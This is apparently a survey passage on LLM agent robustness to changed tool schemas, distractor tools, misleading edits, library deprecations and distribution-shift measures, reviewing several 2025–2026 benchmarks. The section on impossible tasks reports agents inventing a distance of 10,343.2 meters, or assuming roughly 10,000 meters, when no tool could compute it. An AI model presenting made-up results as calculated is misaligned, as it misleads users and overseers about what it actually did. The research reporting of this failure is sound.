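Distractors seem to hurt stronger models less. On BFCL, where the edits were more severe and added three distractors, GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points. *ToolMATH* (2026) gave models five distractors along with the tools they needed. Claude 4.6's score fell only from 98.4% to 97.8%, and GPT-5's stayed at 99.2%. But GPT-5 called a tool on only about 5% of the problems, so its score is weak evidence of how well it chooses among tools. Claude's score is better evidence because Claude used tools on about two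 thirds of the problems.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked whether their edits resembled real changes by examining 11 entries from the official changelogs of Notion and Stripe, dated from 2022 to 2026. Six matched the edits to descriptions and arguments. Three resembled the edits to the candidate list, because the company had added or combined neighboring tools. The other two were larger restructurings that the study doesn't cover. The entries show that such changes happen but not how often, and most were the kinds of change that hardly lowered the score on DICE-BENCH.

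### Validation and repair

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also built a repair system that works without training the model:

1. The model writes a call using the changed interface.
2. A program checks the tool name, the required arguments and the structure of the call.
3. If the call is valid, it goes ahead unchanged.
4. If the tool name is missing, the model tries again with the list of visible tools.
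5. For an invalid call to a known tool, the model receives the list of errors and a compact description of that tool, and writes a new call to the same tool.

In the main runs, repair raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 71.7% to 81.3% on DICE-BENCH and from 58.0% to 80.5% on BFCL. A separate set of runs compared repair with simpler ways of giving the model a second attempt.

| Method | DICE-BENCH | BFCL |
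|---|---|---|
| Changed interface, one attempt | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| Same prompt again | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Notice that the call was invalid, with the tool names | 75.3% | 62.5% |
| Validation and repair | 81.3% | 79.5% |

Most of the benefit therefore came from the specific error messages and the constrained new call, rather than from the second attempt itself.

Some of the repaired examples had been wrong with the original interface, so the rise in the total score exaggerates how much of the loss from the change was recovered. Among examples the model had originally answered correctly, repair fixed 19 of 22 new failures on DICE-BENCH and 33 of 45 on BFCL. It broke none of the examples that had stayed correct after the change.

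In step 5 the model has to keep the tool it first named, so repair could not have fixed a call to a distractor. Most of the repaired failures must have been calls with no tool name or with missing or malformed arguments. The distractors therefore seem to have disrupted the writing of the call more often than they led the model to choose the wrong tool.

Repair works only when the model produces something that can be repaired. Llama 4 Scout often failed to name a tool even when asked again, and repair fixed only one of its 11 new failures on BFCL. The checks also added an average of about 3.5 seconds per request in one BFCL run. A valid call can still be wrong. For example, the translated address "Freedom Street" would pass the check.

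### Edits that mislead or leave something out

A decoder can confirm that two schemas lead to the same actions, but not that an agent has enough correct information to choose the right action. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) made three types of edit to that information (missing, redundant and incorrect) across four parts of a task: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation, and the tool contract, which covers the tools' names, arguments and results. The table applies the three types to the shop's `modify_order` tool and adds an equivalent rewrite for comparison.

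| Edit | Example | Can the agent still do the task? | What a drop suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | The tool is now called `orders.update` | Yes, from the schema alone | It relies on familiar wording |
| Redundant | The list also has an unnecessary `edit_order_draft` | Yes, all the true information remains | It is distracted or chooses badly |
| Incorrect | The description wrongly limits the tool to domestic addresses | Only if it can discover the error | It trusted false information |
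| Missing | The schema no longer lists the `address` argument | Only if it can find the argument or ask | It could not recover, or did not try |

A drop in an agent's score is the clearest sign of a weakness when the schema has been rewritten without changing its meaning. If the edit made the schema incorrect, the drop may come from the agent trusting its tool descriptions, which it should usually do. If the edit removed information the agent needs, the best response may be to ask the user a question, so a benchmark that accepts only an immediate tool call would penalize a careful agent.

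Xu and colleagues tried to keep every task solvable. When an edit removed something the agent needed, they let the agent ask a simulated user. A separate language model then checked that each edited task had only one changed part, kept the same goal, still had at least one route to the answer, and still ran. It rejected any task that failed a check.

In one task, the agent had to calculate the value created by an acquisition. The correct calculation was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars. Xu and colleagues deleted the 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could read. The agent neither found it there nor asked the user. Instead, it calculated 4.5 × 466 and reported 2,097 million dollars.

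Incorrect edits can be harder to keep solvable. In one example from the paper, an edit changes the branch name in the user's request from `main` to `release`. Unless some other source mentions `main`, the agent has no reason to suspect a mistake and should follow the request. The model that checks the edits should reject such a case, but its judgment is weaker evidence of solvability than a decoded reference solution.

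The test used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which involves everyday software. Ten models attempted each task in its original form and with 12 edits, one for each combination of type and part. The edits lowered their average score from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. GPT-5.6 Sol lost about 5 points on APEX-Agents, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the highest original score, lost 41.

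Only a quarter of the edits concerned the tools, so these averages mostly reflect other changes. On Toolathlon, the most harmful edit by far was removing information from the user's request. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) also compared changes at several points in a tool call, using seven models. The largest losses came from misleading or incomplete tool results, rather than from changes to tool names and descriptions.

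For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, Xu and colleagues broke down the results of 67 edits to the tool contract.

| Edit | Tasks | Drop in success |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a description with a false one | 19 | 21.1 points |
| Change the list of allowed actions | 6 | 16.7 points |
| Add a tool that doesn't exist | 23 | 4.3 points |
| Remove a tool | 19 | 5.3 points |

The false descriptions appear to hurt performance about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. In one, a tool for reading text files was falsely described as working only with certain file types. An agent that relies on this description may never try the tool on the file it needs, whereas a call to a nonexistent tool produces an error that the agent can react to. But the groups are small, and the rows contain different tasks. The drops correspond to a net loss of four tasks in the first row and one in each of the others.

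The agents gave little sign of noticing that something was wrong. Xu and colleagues read the records of 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the original task but failed the edited one. A few of these may be chance failures, since the model attempted each version only once. In 27 cases it never expressed doubt about a value or conclusion. It expressed a passing doubt in two, and in the remaining case it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user or checking the source again.

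## Models trained on one version of a tool and tested on another

Most of the language models in the equivalent-schema tests were not specially trained on the original schema. Such training can make a new version harder to use. Suppose the shop fine-tunes its agent on thousands of past calls to `modify_order` and then renames the tool `orders.update`. The agent may still write the old name, even though the new one is in the tool list. It may also have learned a sequence of calls that no longer works, for example if the new version needs an order number before looking up the customer.

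A trained agent may score lower on a new version of a tool because of something it learned in training or because the new version is harder to use. Testing the untrained model on both versions helps distinguish these explanations. If the untrained model does about as well on the new version as on the old one, while the trained model does much worse, the drop is probably due to something learned in training.

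### Replacements for old Python functions

Software libraries, collections of ready-made code that programs call, provide many real examples of version changes. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) studied 830 cases from 33 libraries, far more than the 11 changelog entries from Notion and Stripe. In each case, the maintainers deprecated something (advised programmers to stop using it) and named a replacement. The deprecated items were classes (templates for objects), methods (functions that belong to an object) and standalone functions.

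| | Classes | Functions | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 207 | 239 | 384 |
| Replacement is in the same module | 39% | 56% | 80% |
| Parameters differ, among comparable cases | 32% | 41% | 29% |

Most replacements keep the same parameters, so they are close to renaming, though the new function is often in a different module. The parameters changed too in 242 of the 731 cases that He and Xiao could compare, about a third. They excluded another 99 cases because they could not match the old parameters to the new ones, as when `ttest_ind(a, b, axis=0, equal_var=True)` replaced `glm(data, para)`. If those 99 count as changes, the share rises to 41%.

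The sample also leaves out some of the harshest changes, such as functions removed without a replacement, because a case qualified only if the changelog named a replacement of the same kind in the same library. A benchmark that only renames tools therefore covers the milder changes to real software.

In 69% of the cases, the old call still worked in the release that announced the change, and in the rest it had already stopped working. An agent that writes an old call from memory may therefore get the right result for several more releases, and its developer may not notice that the call is outdated until it fails.

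### Code for a stated version

Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, tested whether models can write code for a particular version of a library. They spent over 350 hours building the benchmark by hand:

1. They searched changelogs for documented changes that break old code.
2. For each change, they wrote a short programming problem that states the library and version.
3. They wrote tests and ran each model's code with exactly that version installed.

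The benchmark has 328 problems on 26 Python libraries, in versions released from 2014 to 2023. One problem asks for a violin plot, a chart of how values are distributed, in version 0.13.0 of the Seaborn library. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with the parameter `bw`, but that version requires `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` instead, so the code failed.

OpenAI's o1 scored highest without help, solving 51.2% of the problems. The table shows how two kinds of help changed the scores of three other models. In the first, a search system added as many as three pages of documentation to the prompt. In the second, the model saw the error message from a sample test and could revise its code before the real tests.

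| Model | No help | Documentation | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |

Misra and colleagues see the middle column as a sign that the problems remain hard even with documentation. But the search system found only about half of the relevant pages, so the models often had to answer without them. The scores are also from July 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced these models.

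Misra and colleagues describe their test as in-distribution, because most of the models had probably seen text about all these library versions. The test is difficult because models must choose the right version among several familiar ones, unlike an agent trained on only one. The benchmark also does not measure a generalization gap, since it has no reference score for the same problems in another version. Habits learned from older versions cannot explain all the failures either. Without error messages, models solved only 25% to 50% of the problems about newly added features, compared with 55% to 65% of those about changes in behavior.

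Other benchmarks use new versions made for testing. ToolQA-D uses GPT-4 to change the names, parameters and response formats of tools, and the agent is not told about the changes. The same paper proposes ToolEVO, a method in which the agent uses tree search to explore and adapt to the changes. EvoSchema changes the tables and columns of databases to test whether a model can still write the correct SQL query. To measure the effect of training, researchers also need to control which version the model learned.

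### Household tools in three versions

*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* reports this kind of experiment with ALFWorld, a text game with 3,827 household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it on the coffee table. The researchers trained agents on version 1.0 of the tools and tested them on all three versions below. The calls all do the same thing.

| Schema | Call that moves the agent to a drawer |
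|---|---|
| v1.0 | `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` |
| v1.1 | `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` |
| v2.0 | `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` |

Version 1.1 changes only the names, and version 2.0 also merges tools. The prompt always describes the current version.

The study also varied how much the harness tells the agent:

- The plain harness gives a one-line description of each tool, such as "Move to a receptacle", and the result of the last action.
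- The middle harness adds a list of the tools that the agent can use at that moment.
- The informative harness also explains when each tool works and how it helps to complete a task, and states what the agent is carrying.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B and 7B with two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and GiGPO. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and gives every step of an attempt the same credit. GiGPO also compares individual steps that start from the same situation, so it can give more credit to the more useful steps. Each agent used the same harness in training and testing. The table shows the share of 274 test tasks that the 7B agents completed.

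| Harness | Training method | v1.0 | v1.1 | v2.0 | Untrained, v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | GRPO | 55.6% | 54.3% | 2.7% | 13.5% |
| Plain | GiGPO | 81.0% | 74.9% | 33.2% | 13.5% |
| Middle | GRPO | 76.2% | 78.2% | 63.6% | 26.6% |
| Middle | GiGPO | 83.0% | 83.0% | 37.8% | 26.6% |
| Informative | GRPO | 77.9% | 74.8% | 53.0% | 35.8% |
| Informative | GiGPO | 86.9% | 82.5% | 69.6% | 35.8% |

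Merging the tools hurt performance far more than renaming them. With GiGPO, merging lowered the agent's score by 17.3 points under the informative harness, 45.2 under the middle one and 47.8 under the plain one. But renaming alone could also cause a large drop, as when the 3B model trained with GRPO under the plain harness fell from 56.0% to 19.7%.

The merged tools were not inherently harder to use. The untrained 7B model did better with version 2.0 than with version 1.0 under every harness (13.5% compared with 7.4% under the plain one), and so did the untrained 3B model. This is good evidence that the trained agents' losses came from what they had learned. Even so, five of the six trained 7B agents kept some of their gains when tested on version 2.0. The sixth scored 2.7%, below the untrained model's 13.5%.

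#### Invented tool names

Under version 2.0, about four fifths of the calls by the GiGPO agent with the plain harness had an invalid format, as did three quarters of those by the agent with the middle harness. In the published examples, the agents wrote `GoTo("countertop 1")`, `GoToLocation("shelf 1")` and `goto_dresser()`, none of which exists in any version. They seem to have learned the general form of a call, a short verb followed by a place, better than the exact names. A harness that only translates old names into new ones would not catch these calls. It would also have to work out which action each invented name refers to.

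The agent with the informative harness wrote 95.7% of its calls in a valid format. About a third of those valid calls failed because the action was impossible at that moment, for example when a container was closed. The agent had adapted to the new call format but used the tools less well.

#### How much the harness explains

The researchers conclude that training with an informative harness makes agents more robust to new tool versions. The results mostly support this, but with GRPO the middle harness did better than the informative one under version 2.0 (63.6% compared with 53.0%). The scores are averages over three random seeds, which probably means three tests of the same trained model. If so, the averages do not show how much the results would vary between training runs, and a difference of ten points between two agents could be partly due to chance.

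The comparison also doesn't show whether an agent trained with the informative harness does better because it learned something more general or because it still has the harness's help in the test. That help alone raised the untrained model's score under version 2.0 from 13.5% to 35.8%. Testing agents on version 2.0 with a harness they weren't trained with would separate the two effects, but the study switched harnesses only with version 1.0. There, the 7B agent trained with GRPO under the plain harness gained nothing from the informative one. It scored 55.4%, while the agent trained with the informative harness scored 77.9%. With GiGPO, the difference was only 4.7 points.

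Informative harnesses also take a lot of work to build. In ALFWorld, the simulator can calculate which tools will work at any moment. The shop could do the same for simple rules, such as not allowing address changes after a parcel has left, but it would have to write those rules down and keep them up to date.

A smaller experiment used WebShop, a simulated online shop. Version 1.0 has a search tool and a general `Click` tool, and version 2.0 splits `Click` into five tools, including `ChooseOption` for picking a size or color. The experiment compared a plain harness with a more informative one. Both list the actions available on the page, and the informative one adds a line showing which options the agent has already selected. The success rate of the 3B agent trained with GiGPO fell from 54.7% to 33.5% under the plain harness and from 65.3% to 61.9% under the informative one.

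### Changes in questions, tools, feedback and domain

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, tested a wider range of changes and compared two ways of training. They built 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing and wrote questions such as how far apart two places are or what a child's ticket costs. They replaced the places' names and phone numbers with random ones, so that a model had to use the tools instead of its memory.

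Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 6,050 questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct sequences of tool calls. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, it made its own calls and received a reward that depended mostly on whether its final answer was correct. The table gives the share of 880 test questions that the final versions of the model answered correctly. For the rows marked with an asterisk, the researchers altered one tool at a time and averaged the results over three tools.

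| Change | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Question: surrounded by irrelevant text | 14.0% | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| Tool: random code as its name* | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Tools: order of lookups reversed | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| Feedback: error message names another tool* | 23.1% | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| Feedback: empty result* | 19.8% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
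| Domain: medical services instead of places | 26.8% | 59.2% | 87.8% |

The asterisked scores appear to cover all 880 questions, including those that never need the altered tool, so the losses on the affected questions are probably larger than the drop in the overall scores.

The agent trained by reinforcement learning lost much less performance than the fine-tuned agent in three of the six tests: the random tool names, the error messages that name another tool, and the medical domain. The difference was clearest when a tool returned an error with a recommendation to use another tool. The agent trained by reinforcement learning usually switched, while the fine-tuned agent often continued as if the first call had worked. In one case the fine-tuned agent received an error message stating that the distance tool now required `mode=3`. It misread the number as information about the two places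 and looked up a phone number instead of correcting the call.

But the agent trained by reinforcement learning lost 30 points when irrelevant text surrounded the question, while the fine-tuned agent lost only seven. A customer who tells a long story before asking for a refund would presumably cause the same problem. The agent trained by reinforcement learning also lost slightly more points than the fine-tuned one when the order of lookups changed or a tool returned an empty result. Reinforcement learning therefore did not make the agent more robust in general.

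Lv and colleagues attribute the differences to the training methods. They think fine-tuning ties the model to the names of the tools, while reinforcement learning forces it to read the descriptions. But the two methods also exposed the model to different data. The fine-tuning examples contained only successful calls, whereas reinforcement learning let the model make mistakes and see error codes. That experience may account for some of reinforcement learning's advantage in the feedback tests.

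They also write that robustness declines as fine-tuning continues, but their detailed results do not show a steady decline. When tools had random codes as names, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose for all three tools, from 42–59% at the first checkpoint to 60–68% at the last.

#### When the order of calls changes

Both trained agents lost about half of their accuracy when Lv and colleagues reversed the order in which the tools depend on one another. In the original version, the agent can look up a place's coordinates by its name, its phone number by its coordinates, and its name by its phone number. To find the phone number of a named place, it therefore has to make two calls:

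name → coordinates → phone number

In the reversed version, it can get the phone number directly from the name. But to find the coordinates, which used to take one call, it now needs the phone number first:

name → phone number → coordinates

The tool descriptions explain the new order, but both agents often acted as if the old one still applied. Even so, their final scores were about twice the untrained model's 20.2%. After 200, 400 and 600 training steps, the fine-tuned model scored between 13% and 17%, below the untrained model. It then jumped from 15.1% to 39.7% in the last 200 steps, although its accuracy with the original tools hardly changed. A developer who tests only with the original tools could easily choose a checkpoint that fails badly on the next version.

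#### When no tool can do the task

Both agents also handled impossible tasks poorly. When the distance tool was unavailable and nothing could replace it, the fine-tuned agent reported a distance of 10,343.2 meters as though it had calculated it. The agent trained by reinforcement learning noted in one case that the tool was unavailable, then assumed a distance of "approximately 10000 meters". This agent sometimes refused to answer, but the fine-tuned agent almost never did. Every training question had an answer, so neither kind of training had rewarded refusal.

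Most of these results come from simulated tools. As a check, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a real driving-distance service and retrained both agents. The general pattern was the same, although the other 11 tools were still simulated.

### Training on altered examples

If fine-tuning fails because its examples are too uniform, more varied examples should help. Lv and colleagues altered 30% of the fine-tuning examples in three ways:

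- Unexpected feedback: a tool reports, for instance, that it has moved or that a value is out of date, and the example shows how to recover.
- Unsolvable tasks: a necessary tool fails for good, and the example ends with a refusal.
- New wording: another model rewrites the names and descriptions of tools.

They tested the result on four of the hardest changes. In one, which they call a semantic trap, a familiar tool keeps its name but does a different job. For example, the old ticket-price tool now calculates only a service fee, and a new tool gives the ticket price. In the table, the first three columns of figures show the change in accuracy relative to the original tools, and the last shows the share of impossible tasks that the agent refused.

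| Altered examples | Semantic trap | Error names another tool | Reversed order | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4% | −45.3% | −28.0% | 0.2% |
| Feedback only | −30.1% | −3.2% | −27.0% | 1.7% |
| Unsolvable tasks only | −38.9% | −36.5% | −31.7% | 99.2% |
| New wording only | −14.9% | −34.2% | −10.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1% | −5.3% | −9.8% | 99.6% |

The combination nearly eliminated the losses in the first two tests. Because the model still learned by imitation, this result also suggests that much of the earlier difference between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning came from the examples.

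Lv and colleagues write that they generated the alterations without using the types of change in the test, but the two sets of changes closely resemble each other. The training examples include tools that redirect the agent to another tool and tools that fail permanently, as do two of the four tests. Each kind of example also helped most with the test it resembled. For instance, training on unsolvable tasks raised refusals to 99.2% but did little for the test that reversed the order of calls. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' training on a mixture of schemas did not help with kinds of schema change missing from the mixture.

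Reversing the order of calls is the best test of whether the benefit extends to new kinds of change, because none of the three alterations does this. Rewording the tools reduced the loss on this test from 28.0% to 10.6%, perhaps because it made the model read the descriptions more carefully. The size of this benefit is uncertain, because the paper's detailed results give a loss of 52%, rather than 28%, for the ordinary fine-tuned model on what appears to be the same test.

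The shop could take a precaution with little effort by rewriting the tool names in some of its training conversations and adding a few conversations in which a tool fails. To find out whether this prepares the agent for the next real update, the shop would have to test it on a type of change left out of the training examples.

### Larger models in a changing online shop

Both training experiments used fairly simple tasks and small open models from one family, released in 2024. A larger model might learn a particular tool's schema without losing its ability to read a new one. The household study tested a stronger model, GPT-5 Mini, but only with version 1.0 and without further training, so its results do not show whether this is the case.

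The best evidence on larger models comes from Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*. They simulated an online shop with 51 tools and then changed it in three stages. To keep each version consistent, they represented the shop as a graph. The nodes are pieces of information, such as a customer's ID or an order number, and the links are tools that lead from one piece to another. An AI agent proposed each change to the graph and then updated the code and data to match:

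1. It added a service, such as paying in installments, with all the data and tools the service needs.
2. It added shortcuts, such as a tool that goes directly from a customer to everything they have bought.
3. It removed some tools or data.

Automatic tests checked that each new version worked. Li and colleagues repeated the process 50 times, producing 200 versions of the shop (including the unchanged original in each series) and 3,000 tasks. A program simulated the customer and moved on to the next request only when the agent had found the necessary information. The score is the share of requests fulfilled, regardless of which tools the agent used.

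| Model | Original | Service added | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

Li and colleagues compare each version with the original shop, and report that GPT-5 scored 11 points lower when tools were removed. But they made the three changes one after another, so the last version, with tools removed, also includes the other two changes. Between the previous version and this one, GPT-5's score fell by 32 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 25, while DeepSeek V3.2's fell by only three. GPT-5 also made more tool calls, 20.6 per task instead of 14.9, and Li and colleagues found that it kept retrying tools that no longer worked.

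These comparisons are less controlled than those in the household study, because each version of the shop has its own tasks. Easier tasks may explain some of GPT-5's 21-point gain with shortcuts, and harder tasks may explain some of its later loss. Using the wrong tool or an obsolete one was the most common failure in every version, including the original shop, where no tool was obsolete yet. As far as is publicly known, none of the models had trained on the original shop, so we cannot tell from the scores whether training on one version makes the next one harder.

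In a second experiment, which comes closer to that question, Li and colleagues gave the models a record of earlier work in the shop, as either the full history or a summary. Most models then made fewer tool calls, but their success rates stayed the same or fell, apparently because some of what they had learned from the record was out of date. DeepSeek V3.2, however, benefited from both kinds of record. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with the full history but worse with the summary, which Li and colleagues suspect presented old tools as generally available.

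This is learning from text in the prompt, which is much easier to undo than training. If the shop's agent keeps notes on how it handled past requests, the shop can label each note with its tool version and delete the outdated ones after an update. Habits from fine-tuning have no such labels, so the shop would have to find the outdated ones by testing both the fine-tuned agent and the model without fine-tuning on the new tools before the update.

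## How near and far tests differ

Models often do better on a "far" test than on a "near" one, although one would expect them to lose more accuracy on test data that differ more from their training data. Researchers use the two words for different things, and the usual measures of distance capture only some of what makes new data hard. The household agents trained on version 1.0 of their tools mostly followed the expected pattern, since merging the tools hurt the agents' performance far more than renaming them did.

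### Conflicting definitions

The terms "near" and "far" are most common in research on detection, the ability to notice unfamiliar inputs. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, call a test far if its texts come from another domain, and near if they come from the same domain but belong to classes missing from the training data. Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023), in *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*, use HuffPost articles on politics and entertainment as the familiar data, and count CNN and Daily Mail articles as near and film reviews as far. They call HuffPost's business articles, an unseen class, "same-domain", a third type. Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAutoNLU*, use four levels: unseen classes from a familiar category, unseen classes from other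 categories, a different dataset, and gibberish.

Studies of accuracy and confidence use other scales for the distance between training and test data. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) grades distance by topic. For languages, researchers can use ancestry, which places German nearer to English than Swahili is. Tool benchmarks grade distance by how much of a schema they rewrite, as SGD-X does with its five levels of paraphrase.

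| Scale | Reference data | Nearer test | Farther test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes, then domain (Liu, Zhan and colleagues) | Requests to transfer money (near), film reviews (far) | Questions about an account balance | General knowledge questions |
| Source, then kind of text (Pollano and colleagues) | HuffPost news | CNN and Daily Mail news | Film reviews |
| Topic (*Towards Objective Fine-tuning*) | OpenBookQA science questions | ARC science questions | MMLU history questions |
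| Language family | English | German | Swahili |
| Extent of rewriting (household tools) | `Go` | `NavigateTo` | `ReceptacleControl` with an action argument |

The first scale changes the kind of problem as well as the distance. A classifier whose only labels are "complaint", "question" and "order" cannot label a job application correctly, even if the wording is familiar, so it should reject the message. A complaint in a lawyer's letter does have a correct label, so rejecting it would be a failure.

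In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) call the job application a semantic shift and the letter a background shift. They compared two ways of flagging unfamiliar text, one using the classifier's low confidence in its answer and the other using high perplexity, which means that a language model assigns the text low probability. Perplexity worked better on 11 of 12 background shifts, and confidence worked better on both semantic shifts. A detector can therefore score differently on near and far tests because it suits one kind of shift, rather than because one test is farther away.

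### What the measures capture

For the SimCSE similarity scores in BOSS, Yuan and colleagues averaged the vectors, or embeddings, of the texts in each dataset and calculated the cosine of the angle between the two averages:

similarity = 100 × (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the average vectors. Averaging discards information about how much the texts in a dataset vary. Suppose texts about shoes have the vector (1, 0), texts about phones have (0, 1), and texts about both have (1, 1). A dataset split evenly between shoes and phones averages (0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as (1, 1). Its similarity to a dataset in which every text is about both is therefore 100, although the two datasets have no texts in common.

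Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, proposed a measure that keeps more of the variety. They designed it to compare machine-written text with human text, but it works for any two collections:

1. A language model turns every text into a vector.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors from both collections into groups.
3. The program counts what share of each collection falls into each group, which gives two lists of proportions, P and Q.
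4. It measures how far P and Q each lie from a range of mixtures, λP + (1 − λ)Q, and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the proportions are the same.

*SOL* (2026) shows that the MAUVE score also changes with the number of texts and the number of groups, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. If the vector comes from the end of each text, MAUVE can miss changes at the beginning. Averaging over the whole text fixes this, but the score then stays the same as changes grow beyond a fairly low level. According to *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022), the groups reflect syntax and coherence but not several kinds of surface change.

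Another problem, described in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024), is that a single number cannot separate poor quality from low diversity. Similarly, a low MAUVE score for the shop could mean that customers have started sending new kinds of requests, which could make the agent less accurate, or that they have stopped sending old ones, which would not.

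Word overlap is simpler to calculate. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts shared words and short phrases, while Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often each word occurs. Neither accounts for meaning. "I want my money back" and "please refund the purchase price" share no words, although both are requests for a refund.

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) checked whether differences in word frequency predicted the generalization gap in more than 14,000 shifts. For fine-tuned models, the correlation was 0.43 in sentiment analysis and 0.53 in a more detailed version of that task, but between −0.02 and 0.09 in the other five tasks. For models given a few examples in the prompt, it never exceeded 0.20. Part of the reason is that the gaps were often tiny, which left little to predict. *Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika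 and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 measures of the difference between domains over 130 scenarios and found traditional word-based measures reliable, though embedding-based ones did better. It covered only three tasks, including sentiment analysis.

Perplexity comes from the probability that a language model gives to each of a text's T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

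Repetition lowers perplexity, which can mislead a detector that relies on it. One of the test sets used by Arora and colleagues adds "and true is true" five times to ordinary sentences. The perplexity detector had an AUROC of 19.6 on this set, where 50 is chance, so it usually scored the altered texts as more familiar than the originals. Perplexity can also be high when the shift is harmless. A detector tuned on short film reviews detected long ones almost perfectly (AUROC 97.9), but the classifier's accuracy fell by only 1.8 points.

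#### Distances between languages and schemas

Researchers often measure the distance between languages with URIEL, a database that describes each language by features such as its syntax and sounds. According to *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture* (2025), URIEL relies heavily on an atlas with over 80% missing data. *URIEL+* (2024) reports that 1,281 of about 4,000 languages had only default values. Two poorly documented languages can therefore look alike because both lack data. The improved database, URIEL+, has separate distances for ancestry, structure and geography but no combined one, so *Modality Matching Matters* (2025) proposes a weighted average.

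*Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026) tested how well such distances predict transfer between languages. The cosine similarity of URIEL's features correlated with transfer at only 0.15, compared with 0.23 for shared character sequences, which mostly reflect a shared script. But a model that used the individual features explained 49% of the variation in transfer for languages held out of its training, so the features contain useful information that a single distance loses, perhaps because some features matter much more than others.

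Graded schema edits have the same weakness, because the number of characters changed is a poor guide to whether the model has to write a new kind of call. Replacing `modify_order` with a random code changes about as many characters as a renaming can, yet such codes hardly affected most models in the tests of equivalent schemas. Merging the tools in the flat form keeps the old name in full but made Gemma 4 12B fail completely.

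### A nearer dataset that is harder

For each candidate dataset, Yuan and colleagues reported its similarity to their Amazon reviews and the score of a T5-large model trained on those reviews. The model scored 90.94 on the Amazon reviews.

| Test set | Similarity to Amazon | Score | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | 86.02 | 95.63 | Product reviews, two classes |
| DynaSent | 57.30 | 47.38 | Adversarial sentences |
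| Yelp | 49.22 | 89.25 | Reviews of businesses |
| IMDb | 36.67 | 92.69 | Film reviews, two classes |
| SST | 33.70 | 75.16 | Single sentences from film reviews |
| SemEval | 24.74 | 49.90 | Tweets |

By this measure, DynaSent is nearer to Amazon than IMDb is, but the model scored 45 points lower on DynaSent. It scored slightly higher on IMDb than on Amazon. The correlation between similarity and score across the six datasets is only about 0.39, which could easily be due to chance with so few datasets.

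Two features of the test sets explain part of this. IMDb and DSC have no neutral reviews, so the model never has to recognize the class that is hardest to define. DynaSent is adversarial, and without it the correlation rises to about 0.68. Removing IMDb and DSC as well leaves Yelp, SST and SemEval, whose scores fall in the expected order, but three points are too few to establish a pattern.

DynaSent and Yelp have a similarity of 88.99, the highest of any pair in the comparison, but the model's scores on them differ by 42 points. DynaSent's writers were trying to cause errors, and their texts are only about a tenth as long as Yelp's. The average embedding mainly reflects what the texts are about, so it captures neither difference.

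The change in accuracy can also depend on which of two datasets a model trains on. When Arora and colleagues trained a classifier on Yelp and tested it on SST-2, a two-class version of SST, accuracy fell by 9.3 points, but it rose by 0.6 points when they trained on SST-2 and tested on Yelp. A symmetric measure of distance, such as cosine similarity, cannot predict both results because it has the same value in both directions.

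### Real prompts from other times, users and places

BOSS compares datasets that researchers collected for different purposes. In April 2026, Seegmiller and Preum, in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), studied shifts within one stream of real requests. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They took the first prompt and response from 479,000 English conversations and divided them in three ways:

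- By time, into 12 equal periods that they call months. A model trains on prompts up to one month and is then tested on a later month.
- By user group, according to when users first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. Eight groups had enough data.
- By place, using nine cities, states and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

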